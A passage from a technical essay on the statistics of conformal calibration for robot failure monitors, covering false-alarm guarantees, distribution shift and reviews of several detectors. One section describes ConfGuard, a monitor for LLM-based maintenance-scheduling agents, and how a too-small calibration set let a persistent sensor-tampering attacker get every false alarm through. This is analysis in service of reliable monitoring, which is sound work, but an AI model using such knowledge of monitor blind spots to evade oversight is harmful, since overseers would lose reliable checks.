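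Sharing one calibration set also makes tests that pool many rollouts less reliable. An engineer who suspects that a robot has changed might combine the p-values from a batch of rollouts using Fisher's method, a standard test that sums their logarithms. Bates and colleagues show that if there are three test rollouts for every calibration rollout, and both numbers are large, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time does so about 20.5 per cent of the time. Raising the test's critical value corrects this.

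The average false-alarm rate is sometimes the right thing to guarantee. If a company runs 200 robots and calibrates each on its own 50 rollouts, the false-alarm rate across the fleet will be very close to 9.8 per cent, although about 22 of the robots will have a true rate above 15 per cent. If all 200 share one calibration set, their calibration errors don't average out, and the whole fleet may have a rate of 15 per cent. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold needs a stronger guarantee than the average.

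### The PAC-Bayes alternative

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to conformal failure predictors such as the one by Luo and colleagues. In their toy problem, a sensor reading and a hidden disturbance each take a random value between −1 and 1, and the system fails if their sum reaches a known threshold. The predictor sees only the reading. The conformal predictors were calibrated on different data sets, with a guaranteed error of at most 5 per cent. Their average error was below 5 per cent, but the error bars, one standard deviation long, extended above it, so many individual predictors exceeded 5 per cent.

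The Beta distribution gives the expected share of calibration sets whose true error exceeds the target. With 19 calibration examples, the minimum for a 5 per cent target, that share is 38 per cent. With more examples it approaches a half, but the excess error shrinks. The experiment therefore confirms a known property of conformal prediction. It does not show how the rival method would have performed on the same problem, because the plot includes only conformal predictors.

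The rival method comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It trains a probability distribution over neural networks instead of a single network. The engineer fixes a first version, the prior, without using the $N$ environments reserved for the bound, then adjusts it on those environments to get the posterior. With confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the environments, the expected error of a network drawn from the posterior is at most

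$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior. This bound holds for the data set actually collected, and the same data can train the predictor and certify it.

A tight bound requires a great deal of data. Even if the posterior equals the prior, so that $D = 0$, the square root adds 24 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence with 50 environments, and 2 points with 10,000. Farid and colleagues used 20,000 simulated environments for a drone avoiding obstacles and 10,000 for an arm grasping mugs, with half of each set used for the prior. Their bounds on the share of wrong predictions, counting both false alarms and missed failures, ranged from 8.7 to 15.4 per cent. The error rates in simulation were 2.4 to 2.9 points lower, so the bounds are fairly tight with that much data, but few people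 could collect 10,000 rollouts on a physical robot.

A monitor can also miss most failures and still satisfy a low bound on total error. The most reliable grasping policy failed in 12.4 per cent of simulated rollouts, so a monitor with a total error of 8.7 per cent could miss 70 per cent of those failures. Farid and colleagues therefore prove separate bounds for false alarms and misses, but these bounds carry a larger penalty when successes or failures are rare in the data.

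The PAC-Bayes bound still averages over networks drawn from the posterior, and Farid and colleagues drew networks at random in their grasping experiments. Someone who draws one network and keeps it could be unlucky, just as they could be with a calibration set.

The false-alarm rate for one calibration set varies by about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/N}$. For a guarantee about that set, the conformal method's error therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, no faster than that of the alternative, although it starts much smaller. Conformal prediction has been credited with better use of data because its error shrinks like $1/N$, but that error is the gap between the average rate over calibration sets and the target.

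### A stricter quantile

To get a high-probability guarantee about the calibration set, the engineer only has to pick a higher calibration score as the threshold, as Vovk showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). Ten years later, Farid and colleagues wrote that a version of conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. The paper they cite for this is about guarantees for individual inputs, which are a different problem.

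If the threshold is the $j$-th highest of $N$ scores, the true rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if at most $j-1$ calibration rollouts belong to the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$. The engineer chooses the largest $j$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

The true false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. The table compares the threshold that gives this calibration-conditional guarantee with the usual threshold, for a limit of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence.

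| Calibration rollouts | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Usual: 5th-highest score | 9.8% | 43% |
| 50 | Stricter: 2nd-highest score | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 500 | Usual: 50th-highest score | 10.0% | 48% |
| 500 | Stricter: 39th-highest score | 7.8% | 4% |

With the stricter quantile, the monitor misses more failures. Suppose again that the scores of normal and failing rollouts follow bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart. With 50 rollouts, lowering the false-alarm rate from 9.8 to 3.9 per cent raises the miss rate from 24 to about 40 per cent. With 500 rollouts, the stricter quantile raises it only from 24 to 28 per cent.

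Requiring 95 per cent confidence also raises the minimum number of calibration rollouts, from 9 to 29 for a limit of 10 per cent and from 99 to 299 for a limit of 1 per cent. The exact sum is worth using because Vovk's simpler rule lowers the nominal level by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$, which for 50 rollouts is 17 percentage points, more than the 10 available.

The stricter quantile works for one level chosen in advance. A monitor that reports p-values, or an engineer who may change the level later, needs a correction that covers all levels at once. Bates and colleagues construct several. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90 per cent confidence, one raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. With 50 scores, the smallest possible p-value after the same correction is about 0.09. The Python package by Hennhöfer and colleagues includes these corrections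 as an option but provides the marginal guarantee by default.

### When the average hides a bad task

A false-alarm rate that is correct for one calibration set can be an average over very different situations. Suppose 80 per cent of rollouts start with the block near the centre of the table and have a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The other 20 per cent start near the edge, where the arm has to stretch, and have a rate of 41 per cent. The overall rate is 9.8 per cent, but an operator who works mostly with blocks near the edge sees a false alarm in about two out of five rollouts. More calibration data from the same mixture would make the overall rate more precise but would not remove this difference.

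Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that if the average false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of starting positions can have a rate above $\alpha/\delta$. For a 10 per cent target, no more than half of the positions can have a rate above 20 per cent and no more than a fifth can have one above 50 per cent, but a tenth could set off the alarm every time.

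The limits are tighter if the variance of the rate between positions is known. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, at most a tenth of positions can have a rate above 25 per cent. Measuring that variance is difficult, though. Colombo estimates the local error rate from a few nearest neighbours, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images, reports variances of 0.007 to 0.008 for a 5 per cent target. An average over eight neighbours would have a variance of about 0.006 even if the true rate were the same everywhere, so most of the reported variation may be noise.

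A finite threshold cannot guarantee the false-alarm rate at every exact starting position for all distributions. Vovk proves that if positions vary continuously and scores are nonnegative, any threshold with this guarantee must be infinite with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because no calibration rollout started from exactly the new position, so without further assumptions the scores there could be arbitrarily high.

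Vovk's method can guarantee the false-alarm rate for each of a few broad groups. It ranks each new score only among calibration scores from the same group, so each group gets its own threshold and, if desired, its own target false-alarm rate. The group must be identifiable at run time, which is easy when groups are defined by task or by region of the table, and the engineer must define the groups without looking at the calibration scores.

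Each group then needs its own calibration set. If the 50 rollouts come from five tasks, ten from each, the threshold for a task is the highest of its ten scores. The average rate is 9.1 per cent for every task, as the engineer wanted. But each task has a 20 per cent chance of a true rate above 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the overall rate under the pooled threshold, and the chance that at least one of the five tasks exceeds 15 per cent is 67 per cent. Matching the pooled threshold's precision for each task takes 50 rollouts per task, or 250 in total. Five tasks, four regions of the table and two kinds of lighting make 40 groups, which need at least 360 rollouts for the marginal guarantee at 10 per cent and 1,160 for the calibration-conditional one.

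With so few rollouts per group, it may be better to keep one pooled threshold and divide each score by the typical size of scores in its group, estimated from separate data. This doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate for any group, but it can bring the groups' rates closer together.

### Fifty engines where 99 are needed

A calibration set smaller than the required minimum can disable a monitor without anyone noticing. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built ConfGuard, a monitor for software agents that use large language models to schedule maintenance. A neural network predicts how many cycles an engine has left, and an attacker may tamper with its sensor data. The true remaining life, capped at 125 cycles, never increases, and it decreases by at most one per cycle. ConfGuard measures how far a new prediction violates this rule, given the earlier predictions it accepted, and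 refers the decision to a human planner if the violation is too large.

ConfGuard calibrates on complete engine histories and bounds the expected share of a healthy engine's sensor-data windows that it refers to the planner. Arunkumar and colleagues split 100 test engines from NASA's simulated turbofan data into two halves of 50 and used each half to calibrate the monitor for the other.

At a target of 5 per cent, one version of ConfGuard referred 3.0 per cent of clean windows. At 1 per cent it referred none, because that target needs at least 99 calibration engines and calibrating on 50 gives an infinite threshold. A persistent attacker who stayed below the threshold then got false maintenance alarms through every time, compared with 87 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent target. A report on false alarms alone would miss this and make the 1 per cent target look best, because it caused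 no interruptions or labour costs. Using all 100 engines for calibration would meet the minimum but leave none for testing. Even with 99 engines, the threshold would have to be high enough to refer no window from any of them.

The ConfGuard results also show that an average over machines can hide much higher rates on some of them. On a harder data set with six operating conditions, one version referred 4.4 per cent of windows for the average engine, within the 5 per cent target, but at least 13.7 per cent for the worst tenth of engines. In simulated fleets, Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the calibration ten times, each with 50 new engine histories. For one type of prediction error, the average was 3.4 per cent, but one repetition reached 5.5 per cent. They note that a bound on the average allows this.

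### Checking a claimed rate

An engineer can also test the finished monitor on fresh successful rollouts and count the alarms. If there are 2 false alarms in 25 rollouts, the observed rate is 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1 to 26 per cent. Farid and colleagues got almost the same result on their physical arm, with 2 false alarms in 26 successful grasps for the most reliable policy. They let the arm continue after each alarm to see whether the alarm was false.

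| Successful test rollouts | False alarms | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1% to 26% |
| 50 | 4 | 2% to 19% |
| 100 | 8 | 4% to 15% |
| 500 | 40 | 6% to 11% |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10 per cent takes 29 test rollouts if none of them sets off the alarm, 46 if one does and 61 if two do. Even a good monitor, with a true rate of 5 per cent, has only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 rollouts without an alarm. To give it about an 80 per cent chance of passing, the engineer has to plan for roughly 190 rollouts. Measuring a rate near 10 per cent to within 2 percentage points takes about 860.

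For the monitor calibrated on 50 rollouts, the true rate should, according to theory, lie between 4 and 17 per cent for nine calibration sets in ten. A test with 25 rollouts narrows that range very little, but it can help check the assumptions behind the calculation. If a mistake in the calibration had raised the true rate to 30 per cent, the chance of seeing two or fewer alarms in 25 rollouts would be below 1 per cent. At a true rate of 15 per cent, that chance would be 25 per cent, so the engineer could easily miss the mistake.

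## When deployment differs from calibration

A test on fresh successful rollouts measures the false-alarm rate only under the conditions of that test. A monitor is most useful in other conditions, because a policy is most likely to fail when the objects, lighting or task differ from those it learned on. If deployment differs from the calibration data in this way, which is called a distribution shift, the new rollout is no longer exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, and the conformal bound does not apply.

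A modest shift can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Suppose the highest score in each successful rollout is normally distributed and the threshold gives 10 per cent false alarms. If a shift raises the mean by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 39 per cent. If it lowers the mean by the same amount, the rate falls to 1 per cent, but the monitor will miss more failures if their scores fall too.

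### Target and measured rates

Robotics papers usually report the true-negative rate, the share of successful rollouts with no alarm, which equals 100 per cent minus the false-alarm rate. The table compares the true-negative rate with the target $\alpha$ for four detectors.

Two of the detectors are for policies that follow written instructions. Hide-and-Seek, the detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, learns from successful and failed rollouts to score the policy's internal activations. Its threshold is a functional band calibrated on successful rollouts. SAFE is an earlier detector of the same kind and has two versions. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the scores, while SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* re-ran SAFE to get the SAFE figures below. For each of three random splits, it held out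 three of ten simulated tasks and set the threshold on rollouts of the other seven.

| Conditions | Detector | Calibration rollouts | Test rollouts | $\alpha$ | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | FAIL-Detect, simulation | 747–989 | 1,000 per task | 5% | not reported as a number |
| Matched | FAIL-Detect, robot, band set for each setting | 17–30 | 20 per setting | 5% | not reported as a number |
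| Matched | Hide-and-Seek, seen tasks | 35 | 105 | 15–25% | ≈ 94% |
| Matched | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | 35 | 105 | 15–25% | ≈ 94% |
| Matched | SAFE-LSTM, seen tasks | 35 | 105 | 15–25% | ≈ 89% |
| Shifted | FAIL-Detect, simulation, camera bump | 747–989 | 2,000 per task | 5% | not reported as a number |
| Shifted | FAIL-Detect, robot, band from normal conditions | 17–30 | 50 per setting | 5% | "close to zero" at times |
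| Shifted | Hide-and-Seek, unseen tasks | about 88 | 150 | 15–25% | ≈ 93% |
| Shifted | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks | about 88 | 150 | 15–25% | ≈ 90% |
| Shifted | SAFE-LSTM, unseen tasks | about 88 | 150 | 15–25% | ≈ 49% |
| Partly shifted | FIPER, sorting blocks | 50 | 400 | 1–10% | 57% |
| Partly shifted | FIPER, stacking blocks | 50 | 800 | 1–10% | 62% |
| Partly shifted | FIPER, pushing a T-shape | 50 | 300 | 1–10% | 44% |
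| Shifted | FIPER, folding a rope | 10 | 20 | 1–10% | 70% |
| Shifted | FIPER, pushing a chair | 10 | 20 | 1–10% | 93% |

Xu and colleagues plot the true-negative rates of FAIL-Detect as bars without printing the values. The Hide-and-Seek paper does not report the rates marked ≈ either, but they follow from two accuracies that it does report. Balanced accuracy $B$ is the plain average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate. Weighted accuracy $W$ averages the same two rates in proportion to the numbers of failures and successes. If a share $\beta$ of rollouts succeed, solving the two equations gives

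$$\text{true-negative rate} = \frac{W - 2(1-\beta)B}{2\beta - 1}.$$

The policy in these rows, $\pi_0$, succeeded in 84.2 per cent of rollouts. For SAFE-LSTM on unseen tasks, $W = 0.528$ and $B = 0.609$, so the true-negative rate is about 0.49. The success rate on the held-out tasks alone may differ, but any value between 80 and 90 per cent changes the results by less than 3 percentage points. The calculation is useless for the paper's other policies because about half of their rollouts succeed, which makes the divisor close to zero.

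When calibration and deployment conditions match, the measured false-alarm rates are consistent with the theory. The three detectors with reported rates flagged between 6 and 11 per cent of successful rollouts, against targets that average 20 per cent. ConfGuard, the maintenance monitor, stayed below its 5 per cent target on average when the calibration and test engines came from the same simulated data. FAIL-Detect could have tested the theory much more precisely, because its policy for moving a can succeeded in 98 per cent of 1,000 normal rollouts, enough to measure a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

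On unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate of Hide-and-Seek barely changed, while that of SAFE-LSTM rose from about 11 to about 51 per cent. The rate also rose, from about 14 to about 55 per cent, for a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far activations lie from those of successful and failed training rollouts. The paper states that exchangeability "holds approximately" on unseen tasks because successful rollouts have similar scores on seen and unseen tasks. The figures support this for Hide-and-Seek but not for the other two detectors, which were calibrated on the same rollouts and tested on the same new tasks.

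Calibration still helped on unseen tasks. By the same calculation, Hide-and-Seek would have flagged about 28 per cent of successful rollouts with its alarm threshold fixed at 0.5, the middle of its scale, compared with 7 per cent using the conformal band.

### A bumped camera and a crumpled towel

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect under several deliberate changes in conditions. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 centimetres during the rollout, as if someone had knocked it. The tasks were placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can, assembling a frame and passing a hammer between two arms. The bump made the tasks harder for the policy, whose success rate fell from 98 to 84 per cent with the can, from 85 to 63 with the hammer and from 77 to 53 with the frame. Xu and colleagues kept the threshold band from normal conditions and report that it still identified failures well.

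They then used a real two-armed robot, which either folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table, or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. For the folding task, they crumpled the towel beforehand and put a blue spatula next to it, which never appeared in the training data. For the spill, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. In a third test, a person pulled the red towel out of place after the first fold. They regard this as a difficult case within normal conditions.

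When the robot's starting conditions changed, most of the scores tested became less accurate with bands calibrated under normal conditions. In some cases the monitor flagged nearly every successful rollout, although the target was 5 per cent. Each band's width was set from only 12 to 23 rollouts, but an unlucky calibration set cannot explain a false-alarm rate near 100 per cent. Even with 12 rollouts, the chance of a true false-alarm rate above 50 per cent is less than 1 in 4,000 if the test conditions match the calibration conditions.

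Xu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to low-quality successes. The robot often completed the changed tasks slowly or with jerky movements, and these rollouts scored higher than normal successes. They also found that the real-robot policies were more sensitive to the changes than the simulated policies were to the camera bump. Towel folding succeeded in 96 per cent of rollouts under normal conditions but in only 58 per cent with the crumpled towel.

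They addressed this by calibrating a new band on successful rollouts from each changed setting, which made most scores more accurate. It is uncertain how close the false-alarm rate came to 5 per cent, because the rollouts used for calibration could not also be used for testing. In the crumpled-towel setting, 20 test rollouts remained, 12 of them successful. One false alarm among 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.2 and 38 per cent.

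Recalibration can also make the monitor miss more failures. Suppose again that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for successes and 2 for failures. A threshold of 1.64 then gives 5 per cent false alarms and detects 64 per cent of failures. If a new setting raises the mean score of successes to 1 but leaves the failures unchanged, the old threshold gives 26 per cent false alarms. Recalibrating moves the threshold to 2.64, which restores the 5 per cent rate but reduces detection to 26 per cent. If the failures' scores also rise by 1, recalibrating returns both rates to their original values. The two cases cannot be told apart from the false-alarm rate alone.

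Using a separate band for each setting requires successful rollouts from that setting and someone to notice when the setting changes. An engineer can meet both requirements for a planned change, such as a new batch of towels, but separate bands don't help when the spatula appears for the first time during a working day.

### The same threshold rule with different scores

Römer and colleagues created shifts by changing block sizes, target positions and the starting positions of a rope and a chair. The FIPER rates in the table are for their preferred threshold, which has no per-rollout guarantee even under normal conditions, so part of the excess is not caused by the shift. Their appendix also covers four scores with a constant threshold, whose guarantee holds when deployment conditions match calibration. The target rates again range from 1 to 10 per cent and average 5.5 per cent.

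| False alarms among successful rollouts | Sorting | Stacking | T-shape | Rope | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, consistency of successive plans | 14% | 4% | 7% | 36% | 25% |
| logpZO, likelihood of the observation | 23% | 10% | 7% | 24% | 17% |
| RND-A, unfamiliarity of the action | 19% | 15% | 20% | 8% | 36% |
| RND-OE, unfamiliarity of the observation | 74% | 58% | 69% | 33% | 39% |
| *Successful test rollouts, approximately* | *260* | *336* | *104* | *10* | *13* |
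| *Share of these from altered conditions* | *66%* | *64%* | *42%* | *all* | *all* |

All four scores used the same test rollouts and threshold rule. If the test conditions had matched the calibration conditions, and the calibration rollouts had not been used to build the scores, all four false-alarm rates would have been about 5.5 per cent. In the stacking task, however, the highest rate was more than ten times the lowest. RND-OE can respond directly to a block of an unusual size, whereas STAC raises an alarm only if the block makes successive plans inconsistent.

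Römer and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to the fact that their bounds cover only normal conditions, but this cannot fully explain the rate for RND-OE. RND-OE flagged 69 per cent of the successful rollouts with the T-shape, and only 42 per cent of those rollouts came from altered conditions. Even if it flagged every success under altered conditions, it must also have flagged at least 46 per cent of the successes under normal conditions. The likely cause is that Römer and colleagues trained the RND-OE network on the same 50 rollouts that set its threshold. They suggest that separate data might bring the rates closer to the target. But they also trained logpZO on the calibration rollouts, and it flagged only 7 per cent of the same successes, so this reuse affects some scores much more than others.

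A monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate under shift because its score hardly responds to anything. In the sorting task, STAC flagged 14 per cent of successes but only 9 per cent of failures.

### What balanced accuracy leaves out

Most comparisons of these detectors rank them by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to a one-percentage-point rise in detection and a one-point fall in false alarms. FIPER has a balanced accuracy of 0.78 with either a functional band or its step-by-step threshold. An operator would notice the difference between the two within a day, because the band has a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent and detects 72 per cent of failures, while the step-by-step threshold has a false-alarm rate of 35 per cent and detects 91 per cent.

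A fall in balanced accuracy on new tasks can also have two causes, more false alarms or a lower detection rate. For SAFE-LSTM it fell from 0.774 to 0.609, entirely because false alarms increased, while the detection rate rose slightly, from about 66 to 73 per cent. For SAFE-MLP it fell from 0.870 to 0.801, mostly because the detection rate dropped from about 80 to 70 per cent. Recalibrating on successes from the new tasks could fix SAFE-LSTM's false alarms but would lower its detection rate somewhat. SAFE-MLP would gain much less, because it flagged only about 10 per cent of successes on the new tasks.

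The Hide-and-Seek paper reports balanced accuracy but not weighted accuracy for its experiments on a physical robot arm, so the false-alarm rates there are unknown. With coloured cubes, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy fell from 0.992 on seen tasks to 0.797 on an unseen one, and Hide-and-Seek's fell from 0.966 to 0.914. With kitchen objects, SAFE-MLP did better on the unseen task than on the seen ones. Each unseen result comes from 40 rollouts of one task per split, so the choice of task may affect the results as much as the choice of detector.

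For FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on the robot. A value of 0.76 could mean 5 per cent false alarms with 57 per cent detection, or 40 per cent false alarms with 92 per cent detection. Both averages also use whichever score did best in each test, and an engineer could not know in advance which score that would be.

Weighted accuracy also needs care, because papers define it in opposite ways. Hide-and-Seek weights the true-negative rate by the share of successes, which gives the proportion of correct verdicts. The formula in Xu and colleagues' paper weights the detection rate by the share of successes instead. If 90 per cent of rollouts succeed, a monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0.1 by the Hide-and-Seek definition and 0.9 by the other.

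### Where the shift comes from

A new task or object is the most obvious source of shift. Others arise while the robot keeps doing the same job.

Wear shifts the scores gradually. If a loosening gripper raises the mean score by a hundredth of a standard deviation each day, the daily change is too small to notice, but after 100 days the false-alarm rate will have risen from 10 to 39 per cent. Betting on one p-value per rollout can detect this drift, and an online rule can adapt to it if someone supplies the outcomes.

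Updating the policy can change the meaning of the score. RND-OE uses the output of the policy's image encoder, and Hide-and-Seek uses the policy's internal activations. Retraining the policy changes these values for the same camera image, so the engineer has to retrain the detector as well as collect new calibration rollouts.

A monitor can raise more false alarms after the policy improves, even if its score does not depend on the policy's internals. Suppose a fifth of all starting positions are hard, and the old policy succeeds from a quarter of the hard positions and all the easy ones. The alarm goes off in 80 per cent of successful rollouts from hard positions and 5 per cent of those from easy positions, so the overall false-alarm rate is 9.4 per cent. If the new policy succeeds from three quarters of the hard positions, and the alarm rates for the two kinds of success stay the same, the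 overall rate rises to 16.8 per cent, because rollouts from hard positions that used to fail now succeed but often still set off the alarm.

### When the monitor changes the data

The monitor itself can cause a shift, because its alarms change what the robot does next. This doesn't affect the first alarm in a rollout, because until then the robot moves exactly as it would without a monitor. The chance of at least one alarm is therefore the same as in calibration, provided that a normal rollout is defined as one that would have succeeded without interruption.

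After the first alarm, the calibration no longer applies. If a backup controller backs the arm away and the policy then resumes, the policy starts from a position that may never have occurred in the calibration rollouts. The monitor may score that position as unfamiliar and raise another alarm, which sends the arm back again. An engineer who wants a false-alarm rate for the whole system, including resumed rollouts, has to collect calibration data with the fallback switched on. Changing the threshold then changes when the fallback acts, which changes the distribution of later scores. The bound of Sinha and colleagues includes a distance term that allows for such differences, but it does not give the value of that term.

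Recalibrating on deployment records can raise the false-alarm rate. If every alarm ends the rollout, the records contain only successes that stayed below the threshold. A new 10 per cent threshold set from these records flags the top tenth of the successes that the old threshold let through, so the true false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent. After four such recalibrations it is 41 per cent, even though the robot and its surroundings have not changed. To correct for the missing successes, the engineer can let a random sample of flagged rollouts continue under supervision, where this is safe, and give the successes among them extra weight. If one flagged rollout in five continues, each success among them counts five times.

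Using the score to choose actions is another form of feedback. In one experiment with Hide-and-Seek, the robot sampled several candidate movements at each decision and carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk of failure. This raised the success rate of $\pi_0$ from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent. But a robot that chooses low-scoring movements will usually have lower scores than the calibration rollouts, whether or not it is about to fail. A monitor that uses the same score for alarms therefore needs calibration rollouts collected with this selection switched on.

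### Reweighting the calibration rollouts

Sometimes the engineer knows exactly how the mixture of situations has changed. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas showed in 2019 how conformal prediction can use this knowledge. Let $x$ describe the situation, for example the starting position of a block. Each calibration rollout gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ in deployment}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ in calibration}},$$

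which is called the likelihood ratio. The new rollout also gets a weight, from its own $x$. The threshold is the lowest calibration score at which the weights of all scores up to and including it reach a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, counting the new rollout's weight in the total.

With a known shift, the chance that a given one of the $N+1$ scores is the new one is proportional to its weight, instead of equal for all scores as in the original rank argument. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the false-alarm rate is again at most $\alpha$.

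In an earlier example, the block started near the centre of the table in 80 per cent of rollouts and near the edge in the other 20 per cent. The false-alarm rate was 2 per cent for centre rollouts and 41 per cent for edge rollouts. If half of the deployed rollouts start near the edge, the overall rate rises from 9.8 to 21.5 per cent. Reweighting gives each edge rollout a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and each centre rollout a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. With 40 centre and 10 edge rollouts, the weighted set is about as informative as 32 equally weighted rollouts. The new threshold depends heavily on the 10 edge rollouts, so it can be further off if those 10 happen to be unrepresentative.

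Both probabilities in the ratio must refer to successful rollouts, since the calibration set contains no others. If the robot fails more often when it starts near the edge, those starts make up a smaller share of successful rollouts than of all rollouts.

The correction has two strict requirements. First, every situation that occurs in deployment must also be possible in calibration. If no calibration rollout could have involved a green towel, the ratio and the threshold are both infinite. Second, $x$ must capture everything about the shift that affects the score. This would be hard in a case Römer and colleagues describe, where they rotated a rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first camera images did not reveal the rotation, so weights based on the first image could not correct for this shift. The difference appeared only when the rope sprang back after the robot had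 laid down one end.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

An engineer who cannot describe the shift may still be able to limit its size. Suppose the total variation distance between the scores of successful rollouts in calibration and in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$. By the definition of that distance, no event can be more than $\varepsilon$ more probable in deployment. For any fixed threshold $c$,

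$$P_{\text{deployment}}(S > c) \le P_{\text{calibration}}(S > c) + \varepsilon.$$

The new rollout is independent of the calibration set, so we can average both sides over the random threshold. The first term on the right is then at most $\alpha$, and the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. A shift of 0.05 therefore raises a 10 per cent bound to 15 per cent. This worst case occurs if the shift moves 5 per cent of rollouts from below the threshold to above it.

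The engineer can keep the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent despite the shift by calibrating at 5 per cent, which requires 19 rollouts rather than 9. The resulting higher threshold is called a robust quantile. If the shift $\varepsilon$ is as large as the target rate $\alpha$, only an infinite threshold gives the guarantee.

For a normal distribution, a distance of 0.05 is a small shift, equivalent to moving the mean by an eighth of a standard deviation. That would raise the actual false-alarm rate from 10 to 12.4 per cent. Moving the mean by a full standard deviation gives a distance of 0.38. A threshold calibrated this way cannot allow for a shift that large at any target rate below 38 per cent, and the shifts in the robot towel experiments were probably larger.

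Yiqi Zhao, Lars Lindemann and colleagues applied robust quantiles to runtime monitoring in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023). STL stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the goal within 20 seconds and never come within half a metre of a person". Their monitor predicts the rest of the trajectory and checks whether the trajectory will meet the requirement, with a margin for prediction errors. They calibrate the margin on trajectories from the design phase, then enlarge it to cover any deployment distribution within a stated distance of the design-phase distribution. They measure this distance with f-divergences, a family that includes total variation.

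The user has to supply the limit on the distance. For a one-sided threshold, the user only needs to know how much the share of scores above any given value has changed. Even if the calibration distribution were known exactly, estimating this change to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take about 600 successful deployed rollouts, according to a standard inequality. An engineer who had those rollouts could calibrate a new threshold on them instead. Robust quantiles are more useful when the limit comes from other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's tolerance for joint friction, which an engineer can translate into a change in the scores.

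### Whether an alarm on an unfamiliar success is an error

All the measured rates above count an alarm as false if the robot went on to succeed. For the changed settings on their robot, Xu and colleagues suggest that slow or jerky successes "should potentially be classified as failures", in which case many of the false alarms would count as correct.

Römer and colleagues take the opposite view. They want a monitor to stay silent in unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle, so they designed FIPER to require an uncertain action as well as an unfamiliar observation. They also point out that a time-varying threshold may wrongly flag a robot that misses an object and grasps it on the second attempt. The robot has recovered by itself, but all its later scores arrive late and no longer line up with the band.

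Part of the disagreement is about whether an alarm should be a prediction that this rollout will fail or a warning that the chance of failure is unusually high. A single success proves the prediction wrong but says little about whether the warning was justified. With the crumpled towel, 42 per cent of rollouts failed, compared with 4 per cent normally. If every alarm leads to a stop that prevents any failure, a monitor that raises an alarm on every rollout interrupts about 1.4 successes for each failure it prevents with the crumpled towel, compared with 24 normally. An operator might reasonably accept 1.4 but not 24, although the false-alarm rate is 100 per cent in both cases.

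If a monitor flags every rollout in a new setting, the operator cannot use its alarms to distinguish the rollouts that will fail from those that will succeed. The alarms indicate only that the setting has changed, which the operator needs to learn only once. A separate check before the task starts could report the change, and the runtime monitor could then use a threshold calibrated for the new setting, if one exists.

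Relabelling slow or jerky successes as failures is legitimate if they are unacceptable for the task, for example because the robot is holding a full cup. But researchers should set the limits on duration and jerkiness before anyone sees the alarms, and should apply the same limits to the calibration rollouts. Otherwise, they can dismiss any false alarm by finding something wrong with the rollout, and the measured false-alarm rate is no longer a test of the monitor.
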